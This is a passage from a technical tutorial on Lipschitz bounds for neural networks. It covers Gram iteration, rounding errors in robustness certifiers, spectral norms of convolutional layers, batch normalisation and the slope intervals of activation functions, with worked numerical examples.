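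In their 2023 paper, Delattre and colleagues compared the two methods on 100 random matrices of 2,000 × 1,000 entries, using a full singular value decomposition as the reference:

| Method | Average error | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Power iteration, 10 rounds | −3.3% | 1.1 ms |
| Power iteration, 100 rounds | −0.14% | 10 ms |
| Power iteration, 1,000 rounds | −0.0002% | 104 ms |
| Gram iteration, 10 rounds | +0.0007% | 1.8 ms |
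| Gram iteration, 12 rounds | below +0.000000001% | 2.1 ms |
| Singular value decomposition | reference | 1,470 ms |

Power iteration converges slowly on random matrices because their largest singular values are close together, so each iteration does little to separate the top singular vector from the next ones. Some runs needed 5,000 iterations to converge fully.

Power iteration still has two practical advantages over Gram iteration. It only multiplies W by vectors, whereas Gram iteration multiplies whole matrices. It can also continue from the last u during training, so one round per step is often enough when the weights change little between steps. Gram iteration has to start again at each step.

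### Rounding error

The proof that Gram iteration gives an upper bound assumes exact arithmetic. On a computer, the numbers can overflow. If W has norm 10, ten squarings produce a matrix of norm 10¹⁰²⁴, far beyond the largest double-precision number, about 10³⁰⁸. Delattre and colleagues therefore divide the matrix by its Frobenius norm in every round and keep the logarithms of the divisors. They multiply the factors back in at the end, because otherwise the result would not be a bound.

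Rounding can also push the result slightly below the true norm. To make the bound valid again, the program must track an upper bound e on the Frobenius norm of the rounding error in a matrix product and add e to the computed norm.

Errors of this kind have broken real certifiers. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found that rounding made an earlier certifier by Leino and colleagues compute Lipschitz constants of 0 for models with tiny weights. Repeatedly halving the weights of one layer and doubling those of the next, which leaves the network's function essentially unchanged, could trigger a separate bug in the same routine. For a network altered in this way, the certifier reported that 98.42% of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust to changes of ℓ2 length up to 1.58. Tobler and colleagues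 found successful attacks within that distance for 8,682 of the certified images.

Their own certifier runs Gram iteration on exact fractions, and they proved the program correct with Dafny, a language for verified software. Murray (2026) reports in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that exact fractions are slow, taking tens of hours to compute the norms for one small image classifier. Murray instead runs Gram iteration in double precision, tracks the rounding error and proves that the result never falls below the true norm. This takes 19.5 seconds for the same classifier, and the bounds match the exact-fraction ones to within four parts in 100 billion per layer.

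A correct norm does not account for rounding inside the network. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit of a network's last hidden layer and cancelled it in the output layer. Biases don't affect the Lipschitz bound, so the exact-fraction certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within that radius that the network classified differently when run in single precision. The same search found no such pairs for the ordinarily trained models. Murray's certifier therefore adds a separate bound on how far rounding can move the outputs.

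### Convolutions as large matrices

A convolutional layer slides a small array of weights, the kernel, across an image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The layer is an affine map, so its Lipschitz constant is also the norm of a matrix, but the matrix is huge. For 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32 × 32 image, it is 65,536 × 65,536.

A one-dimensional example shows the structure. Let the kernel be (−1, 2, −1) and the input a row of four pixels. Near the edges the kernel reaches past the input, and zero padding fills the missing places with zeros. The layer's matrix is then

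T = [[2, −1, 0, 0], [−1, 2, −1, 0], [0, −1, 2, −1], [0, 0, −1, 2]].

A matrix like this, constant along each diagonal, is called a Toeplitz matrix. Circular padding instead takes the missing pixel from the opposite end. This puts −1 in the top-right and bottom-left corners and gives a circulant matrix C, in which each row is the previous one shifted cyclically by one place.

Circular padding makes the singular values easy to find. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, derive them with the Fourier transform, as follows. Feed the layer a wave whose value at pixel j is e^(iθj), where θ is a multiple of 2π/n so that the wave fits the n pixels exactly. (Allowing complex inputs does not change the spectral norm of a real matrix.) If K_q is the weight on the pixel q places to the right, the output at pixel j is

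Σ_q K_q e^(iθ(j+q)) = (Σ_q K_q e^(iθq)) · e^(iθj).

The output is the same wave multiplied by a number, the Fourier transform of the kernel at θ. The n such waves are mutually perpendicular, so the absolute values of these n numbers are the singular values of C. For the kernel (−1, 2, −1) the number is 2 − 2cos θ. With four pixels, θ can be 0, π/2, π or 3π/2, which gives 0, 2, 4 and 2, so the norm is 4. The input (1, −1, 1, −1) attains it, with output (4, −4, 4, −4).

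In two dimensions, each wave has a vertical and a horizontal frequency, so an n × n image has n² waves. A layer with several channels still keeps the waves separate but mixes the channels. Each wave has its own small matrix P, whose entry for output channel c and input channel d is the Fourier transform, at that wave's frequencies, of the kernel weights connecting d to c. The layer's singular values are those of all n² matrices together, and its norm is the largest. For the 64-channel layer, this replaces one matrix of 65,536 rows with 1,024 matrices of 64 rows each.

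Sedghi and colleagues need only two lines of NumPy, one for the Fourier transform and one for the singular values. With m input and m output channels, the running time grows as n²m²(m + log n), compared with n⁶m³ for decomposing the full matrix. If we only need the norm, we can run Gram iteration on all the small matrices in parallel, as Delattre and colleagues do.

### Zero padding and stride

This calculation isn't exact for zero padding, which most networks use, because a wave changes shape at the edges. The matrix T above has norm 3.618, a little less than its circular counterpart's norm of 4. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) treats the circular layer as an approximation to the zero-padded one when the image is large.

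However, the circular norm is not always an upper bound on the zero-padded norm. With three pixels, the circular norm is 3 and the zero-padded norm is 3.414. The circular norm is smaller because the wave that the kernel amplifies most alternates between 1 and −1, and this pattern cannot continue around a circle with an odd number of pixels.

We can avoid this problem by computing the circular norm for a slightly larger image. If we add a strip of zeros as wide as half the kernel (rounded down) to the image, the kernel reaches only zeros when it wraps around. The zero-padded matrix is therefore a submatrix of the larger circular one, and a submatrix never has a larger norm. For three pixels we use the four-pixel circular norm, 4, which is above the true value of 3.414. For four pixels we use the five-pixel circular norm, 3.618, which here equals the true value. A layer with a 3 × 3 kernel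 on 32 × 32 images needs the circular norm for 33 × 33 images.

Delattre and colleagues instead keep the image size and multiply the Gram bound by a correction factor, (1/(1 − α))^(1/p). Here α = ph/n, where h is half the kernel width, rounded down, and p is the exponent of the Gram bound. They use the same factor to extend a norm computed for small images to larger ones. In extreme cases the factor is too small. For example, the outer product of (−1, 2, −1) with itself is a 3 × 3 kernel whose circular norm is 9 on a 3 × 3 image and 16 on a 4 × 4 image. With p = 2 the factor is √3, so the supposed bound for the 4 × 4 image is only 15.6. The inequality behind their proof does support the square of the factor, which is close to 1 for large images. With a 3 × 3 kernel, 224 × 224 pixels and p = 32, the square is 1.0097.

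Their 2024 paper also gives a method that doesn't depend on the image size. It repeatedly convolves the kernel with itself, which corresponds to forming WᵀW, then sums absolute values as in the row-sum norm. The kernel's width nearly doubles every round, from 3 to 5, 9 and 17, so memory limits the number of rounds.

A layer with stride s computes outputs only at every s-th position in each direction. This deletes rows from the matrix, so the norm for stride 1 is still an upper bound. To get the exact value, we can treat the pixels between the computed positions as extra input channels. For the kernel (−1, 2, −1) on four pixels with circular padding and stride 2, the remaining rows are (2, −1, 0, −1) and (0, −1, 2, −1), and the norm falls from 4 to √8 ≈ 2.828. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba, 2024) uses this regrouping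 for two-dimensional layers, where each input channel becomes s² channels.

The effect can be large in practice. The first layer of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, has stride 2 and a norm of 8.2. The 2023 comparison by Delattre and colleagues lists 15.91 for the same layer, which is evidently the value for stride 1.

### The norm of the reshaped kernel

A common shortcut is to compute the spectral norm of a matrix R in which each row holds the kernel weights for one output channel. Some training methods constrain this norm instead of the layer's norm. But R only describes how one patch of the image affects the outputs at one position. The layer applies R to many overlapping patches, and their outputs can all be large at the same time.

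For an h × w kernel with stride 1, the norm of the layer lies between ‖R‖ and √(hw)‖R‖. The squared length of the output is the sum of ‖R·patch‖² over all patches, which is at most ‖R‖² times the sum of the patches' squared lengths. Each pixel belongs to at most hw patches, so that sum is at most hw‖x‖² for an image x. Taking square roots gives the upper bound. The lower bound follows from an image that contains the patch R stretches most and is zero everywhere else. The output at that patch's position alone is ‖R‖ times as long as the input.

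For the kernel (−1, 2, −1), ‖R‖ = √6 ≈ 2.449, but the layer's norm is 4 on four pixels with circular padding. Multiplying ‖R‖ by √3 gives a valid upper bound of 4.243. If all the kernel weights are equal and the padding is circular, the layer's norm equals the upper bound. Scaling the weights until ‖R‖ = 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that a layer is 1-Lipschitz; with a 3 × 3 kernel, its constant can be as high as 3. With stride s, a pixel belongs to fewer patches, so the factor falls to √(⌈h/s⌉⌈w/s⌉), where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

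An earlier method, "Fantastic four", arranges the weights in a matrix in four ways, computes the norm of each matrix and multiplies the smallest by √(hw). Grishina and colleagues replace the smallest matrix norm with the spectral norm of the four-dimensional kernel itself, which is never larger. This norm is the largest absolute value that the sum of K_{cdab}·r_c·s_d·t_a·z_b over all indices can take when r, s, t and z are complex vectors of length 1. The replacement works because a two-dimensional wave on the kernel is a vertical wave times a horizontal one. These have lengths √h and √w, so scaling both to length 1 takes out the factor √(hw).

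The theorem gives an upper bound, but the computed number can still be too low. Grishina and colleagues compute the tensor norm with a version of power iteration that improves one vector at a time. The iteration can stop early or settle on a local maximum, so they recommend several restarts. "Fantastic four" can also give too low a number because it uses ordinary power iteration. Delattre and colleagues tested it on a 1 × 1 layer of ResNet18, where its formula is exact, and got 2.03 when the true norm was 2.05.

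### Accuracy and cost for convolutional layers

Grishina and colleagues compared both bounds with the true norms in a trained ResNet18. These are five of its layers:

| Kernel and channels | True norm | Tensor-norm bound | Fantastic four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7, 3 to 64, stride 2 | 8.20 | 14.91 | 28.89 |
| 3 × 3, 64 to 64 | 5.99 | 8.56 | 9.33 |
| 3 × 3, 64 to 128, stride 2 | 2.80 | 3.16 | 6.01 |
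| 3 × 3, 512 to 512 | 16.26 | 17.95 | 18.37 |
| 1 × 1, 256 to 512, stride 2 | 2.05 | 2.05 | 2.05 |

The tensor-norm bound was at most 43% above the true norm on all layers except the first. The "Fantastic four" bound does not account for stride and was about twice the true norm on the 3 × 3 layers with stride 2.

Such errors matter more once we combine the layers. For the whole of ResNet18, Delattre and colleagues used 100 rounds of power iteration with zero padding as their reference. The network bound from Gram iteration was 1.47 times the reference, and the bound from "Fantastic four" was 88 times the reference. Because power iteration tends to underestimate the norm, part of the gap between the Gram iteration bound and the reference may be due to error in the reference.

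Speed matters most during training, when a program may need the norms at every step. In Grishina and colleagues' tests, an epoch (one pass through the training data) took 141.0 seconds without norm computation and 143.6 seconds with the tensor-norm bound. Gram iteration and Sedghi and colleagues' exact method ran out of memory. The result for Gram iteration depends on the implementation, since Delattre and colleagues trained ResNet18 with it. They used an explicit formula for the gradient, which cut the method's memory use on 224 × 224 images from 9.8 to 4.3 gigabytes. On small images, their epochs took 31.9 seconds with Gram iteration, compared with 11.4 without norms, 95 with power iteration and 6,750 with the exact method.

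A certificate requires computing the norms only once, after training, so faster methods have little advantage. Gram iteration on the Fourier matrices of the slightly enlarged image gives an accurate bound, which is guaranteed if rounding error is tracked.

### Average pooling and batch normalisation

Average pooling replaces each k × k block of an image with its mean, separately in each channel. It is a convolution with fixed weights of 1/k². A single block has ‖R‖ = 1/k, because k² weights of 1/k² have Euclidean length 1/k. If the blocks don't overlap, each pixel belongs to only one, and the layer's spectral norm is exactly 1/k. Pooling over 2 × 2 blocks therefore halves the Lipschitz bound in ℓ2. It leaves the bound in ℓ∞ unchanged, because the norm there is 1. For example, brightening every pixel by 0.01 brightens every mean by 0.01. For overlapping blocks with stride s, the patch-counting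 argument gives a spectral norm of at most ⌈k/s⌉/k.

Batch normalisation rescales each channel. During training it uses the mean and variance of the current batch of examples, so each output depends on the other examples too. At test time it uses a stored mean μᵢ and variance vᵢ for channel i, and computes

yᵢ = γᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ)/√(vᵢ + ε) + βᵢ,

where γᵢ and βᵢ are learned and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This is an affine map with a diagonal matrix, so its ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms are all equal to the largest |γᵢ|/√(vᵢ + ε). A channel that hardly varied during training can make this very large. With γᵢ = 1, vᵢ = 0.0001 and ε = 0.00001, the factor is about 95. Delattre and colleagues note that published network constants rarely include batch normalisation. Leaving it out can make a bound invalid whenever the factor exceeds 1.

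When batch normalisation directly follows a dense or convolutional layer, we can merge them by multiplying the weights of each output channel by its normalisation factor. The norm of the merged layer is a better bound than the product of the two separate norms. Suppose the example matrix W is followed by factors of 2 and 0.5. The separate norms multiply to 2 × 6.708 = 13.416, but the merged matrix [[6, 0], [2, 2.5]] has norm 6.382. The merged norm is smaller because the larger factor acts on the first output, while the direction that W stretches most mainly affects the second. Merging is exact only if there is no activation between the two maps.

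## Activations applied to each coordinate

A componentwise activation applies a scalar function φ to each coordinate separately, so we can find the Lipschitz constant of φ first and then extend the result to a whole layer. For two different inputs s and t, the slope of φ between them is (φ(s) − φ(t))/(s − t). Let m be the infimum of these slopes over all pairs and M the supremum. The Lipschitz constant of φ is the larger of |m| and |M|. If φ is differentiable, the mean value theorem makes every slope between two points equal to the derivative somewhere between them, so m and M are the infimum and supremum of φ′.

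*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), which computes Lipschitz bounds for deep networks, calls an activation slope-restricted in an interval if the interval contains all its slopes. Davydov, Proskurnikov and Bullo (2021), in *Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks*, use the same condition but allow the interval's upper end to be infinite. Their condition covers functions such as t³, which never decreases but has no Lipschitz constant.

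### Slopes of common activations

These are the smallest slope intervals for nine activations, with the decimals rounded outwards:

| Activation | Formula | Slope interval | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, t) | [0, 1] | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU, 0 < a < 1 | max(at, t) | [a, 1] | 1 |
| Absolute value | max(−t, t) | [−1, 1] | 1 |
| tanh | tanh t | [0, 1] | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^(−t)) | [0, 1/4] | 1/4 |
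| Softplus | ln(1 + e^t) | [0, 1] | 1 |
| ELU, a > 0 | t if t > 0, otherwise a(e^t − 1) | [0, max(1, a)] | max(1, a) |
| SiLU (swish) | t/(1 + e^(−t)) | [−0.09984, 1.09984] | 1.09984 |
| GELU | tΦ(t) | [−0.12891, 1.12891] | 1.12891 |

In the last row, Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t.

The first three rows follow from the graphs. The derivative of tanh is 1 − tanh²t, which is 1 at t = 0 and falls towards 0 on both sides. The sigmoid σ has derivative σ(1 − σ), which has a maximum of 1/4 at σ = 1/2. The derivative of softplus is the sigmoid, which approaches 1 without reaching it. Softplus still has constant 1, because the constant is the supremum of the slopes. For negative t, ELU has derivative ae^t, which lies between 0 and a.

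Luo and colleagues point out that Scaman and Virmaux gave the constant of the sigmoid as 1. That bound is valid but four times the smallest valid constant, 1/4. With five sigmoid layers, using 1 inflates a product bound by a factor of 4⁵ = 1,024.

GELU and SiLU need more calculation because they dip slightly below zero for negative inputs and then rise a little more steeply than the identity. *Aggregation Buffer* (2025), a paper on graph neural networks, does the calculation for GELU. The first derivative of GELU is Φ(t) + tg(t) and the second is (2 − t²)g(t), where Φ and g are the standard normal distribution function and density. The slope therefore has a maximum of about 1.1289 at t = √2 and a minimum of about −0.1289 at t = −√2. For SiLU, the second derivative is zero where t·tanh(t/2) = 2, at t ≈ ±2.399, and the extreme slopes are about 1.0998 and −0.0998.

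For both functions, the largest and smallest slopes add up to 1. Each function satisfies φ(t) − φ(−t) = t, and differentiating gives φ′(t) + φ′(−t) = 1. A slope of 1.1289 at √2 therefore means a slope of −0.1289 at −√2.

A certificate should round these constants up. *CertViT* (2023), a method for certifying image classifiers built from transformers, reads GELU's steepest slope off a graph as 1.12, which is slightly too low. Over twelve GELU layers, this makes the product of the activation constants about 9% too small. *Aggregation Buffer* uses 1.13, which is high enough for both GELU and its common tanh approximation, whose constant is marginally larger, about 1.1290.

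Some activations have no finite Lipschitz constant. *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (2025) excludes Hardshrink from its table of PyTorch activation slopes for this reason. Hardshrink replaces small inputs with 0 and leaves larger ones unchanged, so its output jumps at the threshold. Two inputs on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close, so the ratio of the change in output to the change in input has no upper bound.

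### From one neuron to a layer

Applying φ to every coordinate of x and y changes each coordinate difference by its own factor. Where xᵢ and yᵢ differ, let dᵢ be the slope of φ between them. Where they are equal, let dᵢ be any number in the slope interval. Then

φ(x) − φ(y) = D(x − y), with D = diag(d₁, …, dₙ).

We call D the slope matrix. It depends on x and y, but its diagonal entries always lie in the slope interval of φ. For example, ReLU sends x = (2, −1) to (2, 0) and y = (−1, −3) to (0, 0). The inputs differ by (3, 2) and the outputs by (2, 0), so D = diag(2/3, 0). The first entry is fractional because the first coordinate crosses zero between −1 and 2. The slope matrix of a ReLU layer can therefore have diagonal entries anywhere from 0 to 1, while its Jacobian contains only zeros and ones.

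For any norm, the definition of the operator norm gives

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖D‖ ‖x − y‖,

so the constant of the activation layer is at most the largest ‖D‖ over all the slope matrices that can occur.

In a weighted ℓp norm, the operator norm ‖D‖ of a diagonal matrix D with entries dᵢ is the largest |dᵢ|. Multiplying by D scales the absolute value of coordinate i by |dᵢ|, so the norm of a vector grows by a factor of at most the largest |dᵢ|. A vector with a 1 in the coordinate where |dᵢ| is largest and zeros elsewhere attains this bound. For weighted ℓ∞ norms, the result also follows from the row-sum formula of Jafarpour and colleagues, because a diagonal matrix has at most one nonzero entry per row and the weights on that entry cancel.

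**In any weighted ℓp norm, a componentwise activation has the same Lipschitz constant as its scalar function φ.** The slope matrix shows that the layer's constant cannot be larger. It cannot be smaller in any norm, weighted ℓp or otherwise, because if x and y differ in only one coordinate, their outputs can differ only in that coordinate, and the ratio of the output distance to the input distance is the absolute slope of φ between the two values.

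The number of neurons doesn't affect the Lipschitz constant if we measure the activation layer's input and output in the same norm, whether ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞. For example, a layer of 10,000 ReLUs has constant 1, just like a single ReLU. If we instead measure its input in ℓ∞ and its output in ℓ2, the constant is √10,000 = 100, the factor for converting between these norms. So in a chain of layers, it is better to change norms at an affine layer, whose mixed operator norm depends on the actual weights.

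### Neurons with different constants

The neurons in a layer can have different activations. PReLU, for example, is a leaky ReLU whose slope for negative inputs is learned, often separately for each channel. If neuron i has constant cᵢ, the i-th diagonal entry of the slope matrix is at most cᵢ in absolute value, and the layer's constant in a weighted ℓp norm is the largest cᵢ. One PReLU channel with a learned slope of 3 gives the layer a constant of 3, even if every other channel has constant 1.

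We can often get a tighter bound by merging each neuron's Lipschitz constant into the next affine layer. If we write the activation of neuron i as cᵢ times a 1-Lipschitz function, and set C = diag(c₁, …, cₙ), the layer is a 1-Lipschitz activation followed by multiplication by C. The next weight matrix W₂ then becomes W₂C. Since ‖W₂C‖ ≤ ‖W₂‖‖C‖, the merged bound is never looser than the product of the separate bounds.

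Suppose we replace the ReLUs in Network A with tanh in the first hidden unit and the sigmoid in the second. Their Lipschitz constants are 1 and 1/4. Using the larger constant for both units, the activation and the output layer W₂ = [1, 3] together have an ℓ2 bound of 1 × √10 ≈ 3.162. If we instead merge the constants into the output layer as the diagonal matrix C = diag(1, 1/4), we get W₂C = [1, 0.75] and a bound of 1.25. The merged bound is much lower because the large weight, 3, belongs to the neuron with the small constant.

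### Norms in which the rule holds

The upper bound for weighted ℓp norms used only one property of the norm, which is that shrinking coordinates never makes a vector longer. A norm is monotone if it has this property for all vectors. In symbols, if |xᵢ| ≤ |yᵢ| for every i, then ‖x‖ ≤ ‖y‖. A norm is absolute if it depends only on the absolute values of the coordinates, so that flipping signs never changes a length. Bauer, Stoer and Witzgall (1961), in *Absolute and monotonic norms*, proved that these statements are equivalent:

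- The norm is absolute.
- The norm is monotone.
- Every diagonal matrix D has operator norm equal to its largest |dᵢ|.

The theorem is stated for complex vectors, but *Condition Numbers and Equilibration of Matrices* notes that the proof of its first equivalence also works for real vectors, which most networks use. For real vectors, we can prove the whole theorem in three short steps.

*An absolute norm is monotone.* Let x′ be x with the sign of coordinate i flipped. Multiplying coordinate i of x by a number t between 0 and 1 gives the weighted average

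(1 + t)/2 · x + (1 − t)/2 · x′.

Since x and x′ have the same length, their weighted average is no longer than x, by the triangle inequality. We can shrink the coordinates one at a time in this way, and changing their signs does not change the length.

*A monotone norm gives ‖D‖ = max |dᵢ|.* The argument is the one for weighted ℓp norms.

*If every diagonal matrix satisfies ‖D‖ = max |dᵢ|, the norm is absolute.* A diagonal matrix with entries ±1 then has norm 1, so it cannot lengthen any vector. Applying it twice returns the original vector, so it cannot shorten any vector either.

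Weighted ℓp norms and many others, such as ‖x‖₂ + ‖x‖∞, are absolute. In all of these norms, a componentwise activation has the same Lipschitz constant as its scalar function.

If every componentwise 1-Lipschitz activation is 1-Lipschitz in a given norm, then the norm is absolute, meaning that ‖|x|‖ = ‖x‖ for every x, where |x| is the vector of absolute values. The absolute value activation is enough to prove this. Moving the input from 0 to x changes the input by x and the output by |x|, so ‖|x|‖ ≤ ‖x‖. Moving it from min(x, 0) to max(x, 0), both taken componentwise, changes the input by |x| and the output by x, so ‖x‖ ≤ ‖|x|‖.

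### Increasing activations need less

This argument relies on the negative slopes of the absolute value. ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, softplus and ELU never decrease, so their slope matrices have no negative entries. For these activations, it is enough that ‖D‖ equals the largest dᵢ for every diagonal matrix D with nonnegative entries.

The norms with this property are the orthant-monotonic norms. An orthant is a region where each coordinate keeps a fixed sign, like a quadrant in the plane. A norm is orthant-monotonic if moving coordinates away from zero within one orthant never makes a vector shorter. Ofir and Margaliot (2026), in *Orthant-Monotonic Norms and Additive D-Stability*, take the characterisation by diagonal matrices from earlier work by Funderlic and use it to study which norms guarantee that extra damping cannot destabilise a dynamical system.

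*Orthant-Strictly Monotonic Norms, Generalized Top-k and k-Support Norms and the L0 Pseudonorm* (Chancelier and De Lara, 2020) lists several equivalent conditions. The most useful one here is that replacing coordinates with zero never increases a vector's norm.

That condition gives an exact test for ReLU. Given a vector x and a set of coordinates to erase, we can choose two inputs that differ by x, both positive or zero in the coordinates we keep and both negative or zero in the others. ReLU passes the kept differences unchanged and turns the others into zeros. If ReLU is 1-Lipschitz, erasing coordinates therefore cannot lengthen x. Conversely, in an orthant-monotonic norm every slope matrix of ReLU has norm at most 1. **ReLU is 1-Lipschitz in a norm exactly when the norm is orthant-monotonic.**

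This class of norms strictly contains the absolute norms. Ofir and Margaliot give the example of a norm on the plane that equals ‖x‖∞ when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign (or one is zero) and ‖x‖₁ when they have opposite signs. The vector (1, 1) has length 1 and (1, −1) has length 2, so the norm is not absolute. ReLU still has constant 1 in this norm, because setting a coordinate to zero never lengthens a vector.

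The absolute value has Lipschitz constant 2 in this norm. The inputs (0, −1) and (1, 0) differ by (1, 1), which has length 1. Their outputs, (0, 1) and (1, 0), differ by (1, −1), which has length 2.

GELU's Lipschitz constant in this norm is also larger than its scalar constant, because some of its slopes are negative. At the input (√2, −√2), its Jacobian is about diag(1.1289, −0.1289), which stretches a small step in the direction (1, 1) by a factor of 1.1289 + 0.1289 ≈ 1.258. A proof about ReLU in an orthant-monotonic norm therefore may not hold for GELU.

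### Norms that mix coordinates

The norm √(xᵀPx) is orthant-monotonic only if P is diagonal. Suppose the entry Pᵢⱼ is not zero. Take the vector with a 1 in coordinate i and zeros elsewhere, and put a small number ε in coordinate j with the opposite sign to Pᵢⱼ. The squared length changes from Pᵢᵢ to

Pᵢᵢ − 2|ε||Pᵢⱼ| + ε²Pⱼⱼ,

which is smaller when ε is small enough. Setting coordinate j back to zero therefore lengthens the vector, and ReLU can do exactly that. Among these norms, ReLU is 1-Lipschitz only in the weighted ℓ2 norms.

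ReLU can more than double distances in a norm with cross terms between coordinates. For example, let P = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]] and define the squared length of x as xᵀPx = x₁² + x₂² + 1.8x₁x₂. The vector (1, −0.9) has squared length 1 + 0.81 − 1.62 = 0.19, since the cross term cancels most of the other two. ReLU maps this vector to (1, 0), which has squared length 1, and maps the zero vector to itself, so it stretches the distance between the two inputs by a factor of 1/√0.19 ≈ 2.29.

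The factor 2.29 is the exact Lipschitz constant of ReLU in this norm. The norm of a slope matrix is a convex function of its diagonal entries, so it reaches its maximum at a matrix whose diagonal entries are all 0 or 1. Keeping both coordinates gives norm 1, and erasing both gives 0. Erasing one, say x₂, gives a norm equal to the maximum of |x₁|/√(xᵀPx). For a fixed x₁, the denominator is smallest at x₂ = −0.9x₁, which gives the vector above.

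The absolute value can stretch lengths even more. It maps (1, −1), with squared length 0.2, to (1, 1), with squared length 3.8, so the length grows by a factor of √19 ≈ 4.36. No 1-Lipschitz componentwise activation can exceed this factor, because the eigenvalues of P are 0.1 and 1.9, and converting to the ordinary ℓ2 norm and back multiplies the Lipschitz constant by at most √(1.9/0.1) = √19.

With r in place of 0.9, the constants are 1/√(1 − r²) for ReLU and √((1 + r)/(1 − r)) for the absolute value. Both grow without bound as r approaches 1, and at r = 0.99 they are about 7.1 and 14.1. If we multiply the operator norms of the affine layers in such a norm and take the Lipschitz constant of each ReLU to be 1, the product can therefore be well below the true constant of the network.

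ReLU can also increase a vector's length under a non-Euclidean norm. Ofir and Margaliot discuss a norm that applies a non-diagonal matrix to x and then takes the ℓ∞ norm, so the length of x is the larger of |x₁ + 2x₂| and |x₁ + 3x₂|. The vector (2, −1) has length 1, and ReLU maps it to (2, 0), which has length 2.

One can repair a norm that mixes coordinates by combining it with its mirror images. Let P′ be the matrix P with −0.9 in place of 0.9. The larger of √(xᵀPx) and √(xᵀP′x) is

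√(x₁² + x₂² + 1.8|x₁x₂|),

which depends only on absolute values, so ReLU has constant 1 in it. Lavrič (2004), in *Monotonicity of the maximum of inner product norms*, characterised all the absolute norms that arise in this way. The number of mirror images can be large. If the nonzero entries of P link all n coordinates, directly or through other coordinates, there are 2ⁿ⁻¹ of them, or 512 for ten coordinates.

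*Contracting Neural Networks* keeps a single, possibly non-diagonal P and does not assume that the activation is 1-Lipschitz in that norm. Instead, it describes each neuron by an inequality. If a neuron's input changes by Δt and its output by Δφ, then

(Δφ − mΔt)(MΔt − Δφ) ≥ 0,

because the slope Δφ/Δt lies between m and M. The method multiplies each neuron's inequality by a positive number and adds them up. These multipliers form a diagonal matrix of their own, separate from P, so the description of the activation stays componentwise even though the norm mixes coordinates.

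### An activation on tilted axes

The same difficulty can come from the activation instead of the norm. Combettes and Pesquet construct a network with two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs that applies tanh along a pair of axes tilted by 30 degrees. Its activation is R(x) = U tanh(Ux), with

U = ½[[√3, 1], [1, −√3]], W₁ = [[1, 3], [3, 3]] and W₂ = [[10, 2], [7, 4]].

The matrix U preserves Euclidean length and is its own inverse, so R is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2 and the product bound ‖W₂‖‖W₁‖ ≈ 66.29 holds. But R mixes the coordinates, so its slope matrix is UDU, which is usually not diagonal, rather than the diagonal matrix D.

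Combettes and Pesquet prove a result that requires componentwise activations. If the activations are also averaged, as tanh is, and no weight is negative, the norm of the product of the weight matrices is a Lipschitz bound. With ordinary tanh, this gives the network the bound ‖W₂W₁‖ ≈ 54.72. With the tilted activation, moving the input (−3.4, 2) by 0.0001 × (1, √3) moves the output 58.18 times as far, so 54.72 is not a valid bound even though the weights are all positive.

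We can see why by merging U with the weights. The network is identical to one with ordinary tanh and weight matrices UW₁ and W₂U. All entries of W₂U are positive, but the second row of UW₁ is negative, so the theorem does not apply. At the chosen input, the slopes of the two tanh units are about 0.977 and 0.0002, so the second unit is nearly flat and no longer offsets the first. Combettes and Pesquet compute a bound of 59.54 for the merged network by maximising over slope matrices. This bound is the true constant, because an input can put the first unit at slope 1 while the second unit's slope is as close to 0 as we like.

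The tilted activation is not 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞ because, with slopes 1 and 0, UDU = ¼[[3, √3], [√3, 1]], whose largest absolute row sum is (3 + √3)/4 ≈ 1.183. The general rule for componentwise activations therefore requires the norm and the activation to be compatible with the same coordinates. Activations that sort their inputs are not componentwise either and need a separate argument.

### What the slope interval adds

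ReLU and the absolute value both have constant 1, but replacing one with the other can change a network's constant. Network B, with W₁ = (1, −1)ᵀ and W₂ = [1, 1], has constant 1. If we replace both ReLUs with absolute values, it computes |x| + |−x| = 2|x|, which has constant 2.

Between two inputs, the output changes by W₂DW₁ = d₁ − d₂ times the change in input, where D is the diagonal matrix of the activation slopes d₁ and d₂. With ReLU, both slopes lie between 0 and 1, so their difference is at most 1 in absolute value. With the absolute-value activation, one slope can be 1 while the other is −1, which gives a difference of 2. A method that uses only the activations' Lipschitz constant of 1 gives both networks the same bound, so its bound for the ReLU network must be at least 2.

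Combettes and Pesquet express part of this extra information in one number. They call an activation R α-averaged, for α between 0 and 1, if

R(x) = (1 − α)x + αQ(x)

for some map Q that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2. An averaged activation is thus a weighted mean of the identity and a 1-Lipschitz map, and α is the weight of the latter. At α = 0 the activation is the identity. At α = 1 it can be any 1-Lipschitz map. ReLU is ½t + ½|t|, so it is averaged with weight 1/2.

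A scalar activation R is averaged with weight α if R(x) = (1 − α)x + αQ(x) for some 1-Lipschitz function Q. The slopes of Q lie between −1 and 1, so those of R lie between 1 − 2α and 1. Conversely, if the slopes of R lie in that interval, solving for Q gives a 1-Lipschitz map. The smallest weight for an activation with slope interval [m, M] and M ≤ 1 is therefore (1 − m)/2.

| Activation | Lower end of slopes, m | Smallest α |
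|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU with a = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| ReLU, tanh, softplus, sigmoid | 0 | 0.5 |
| SiLU multiplied by 10/11 | −0.091 | about 0.545 |
| Gaussian, e^(−t²) | −0.858 | 0.929 |
| Absolute value, sine | −1 | 1 |

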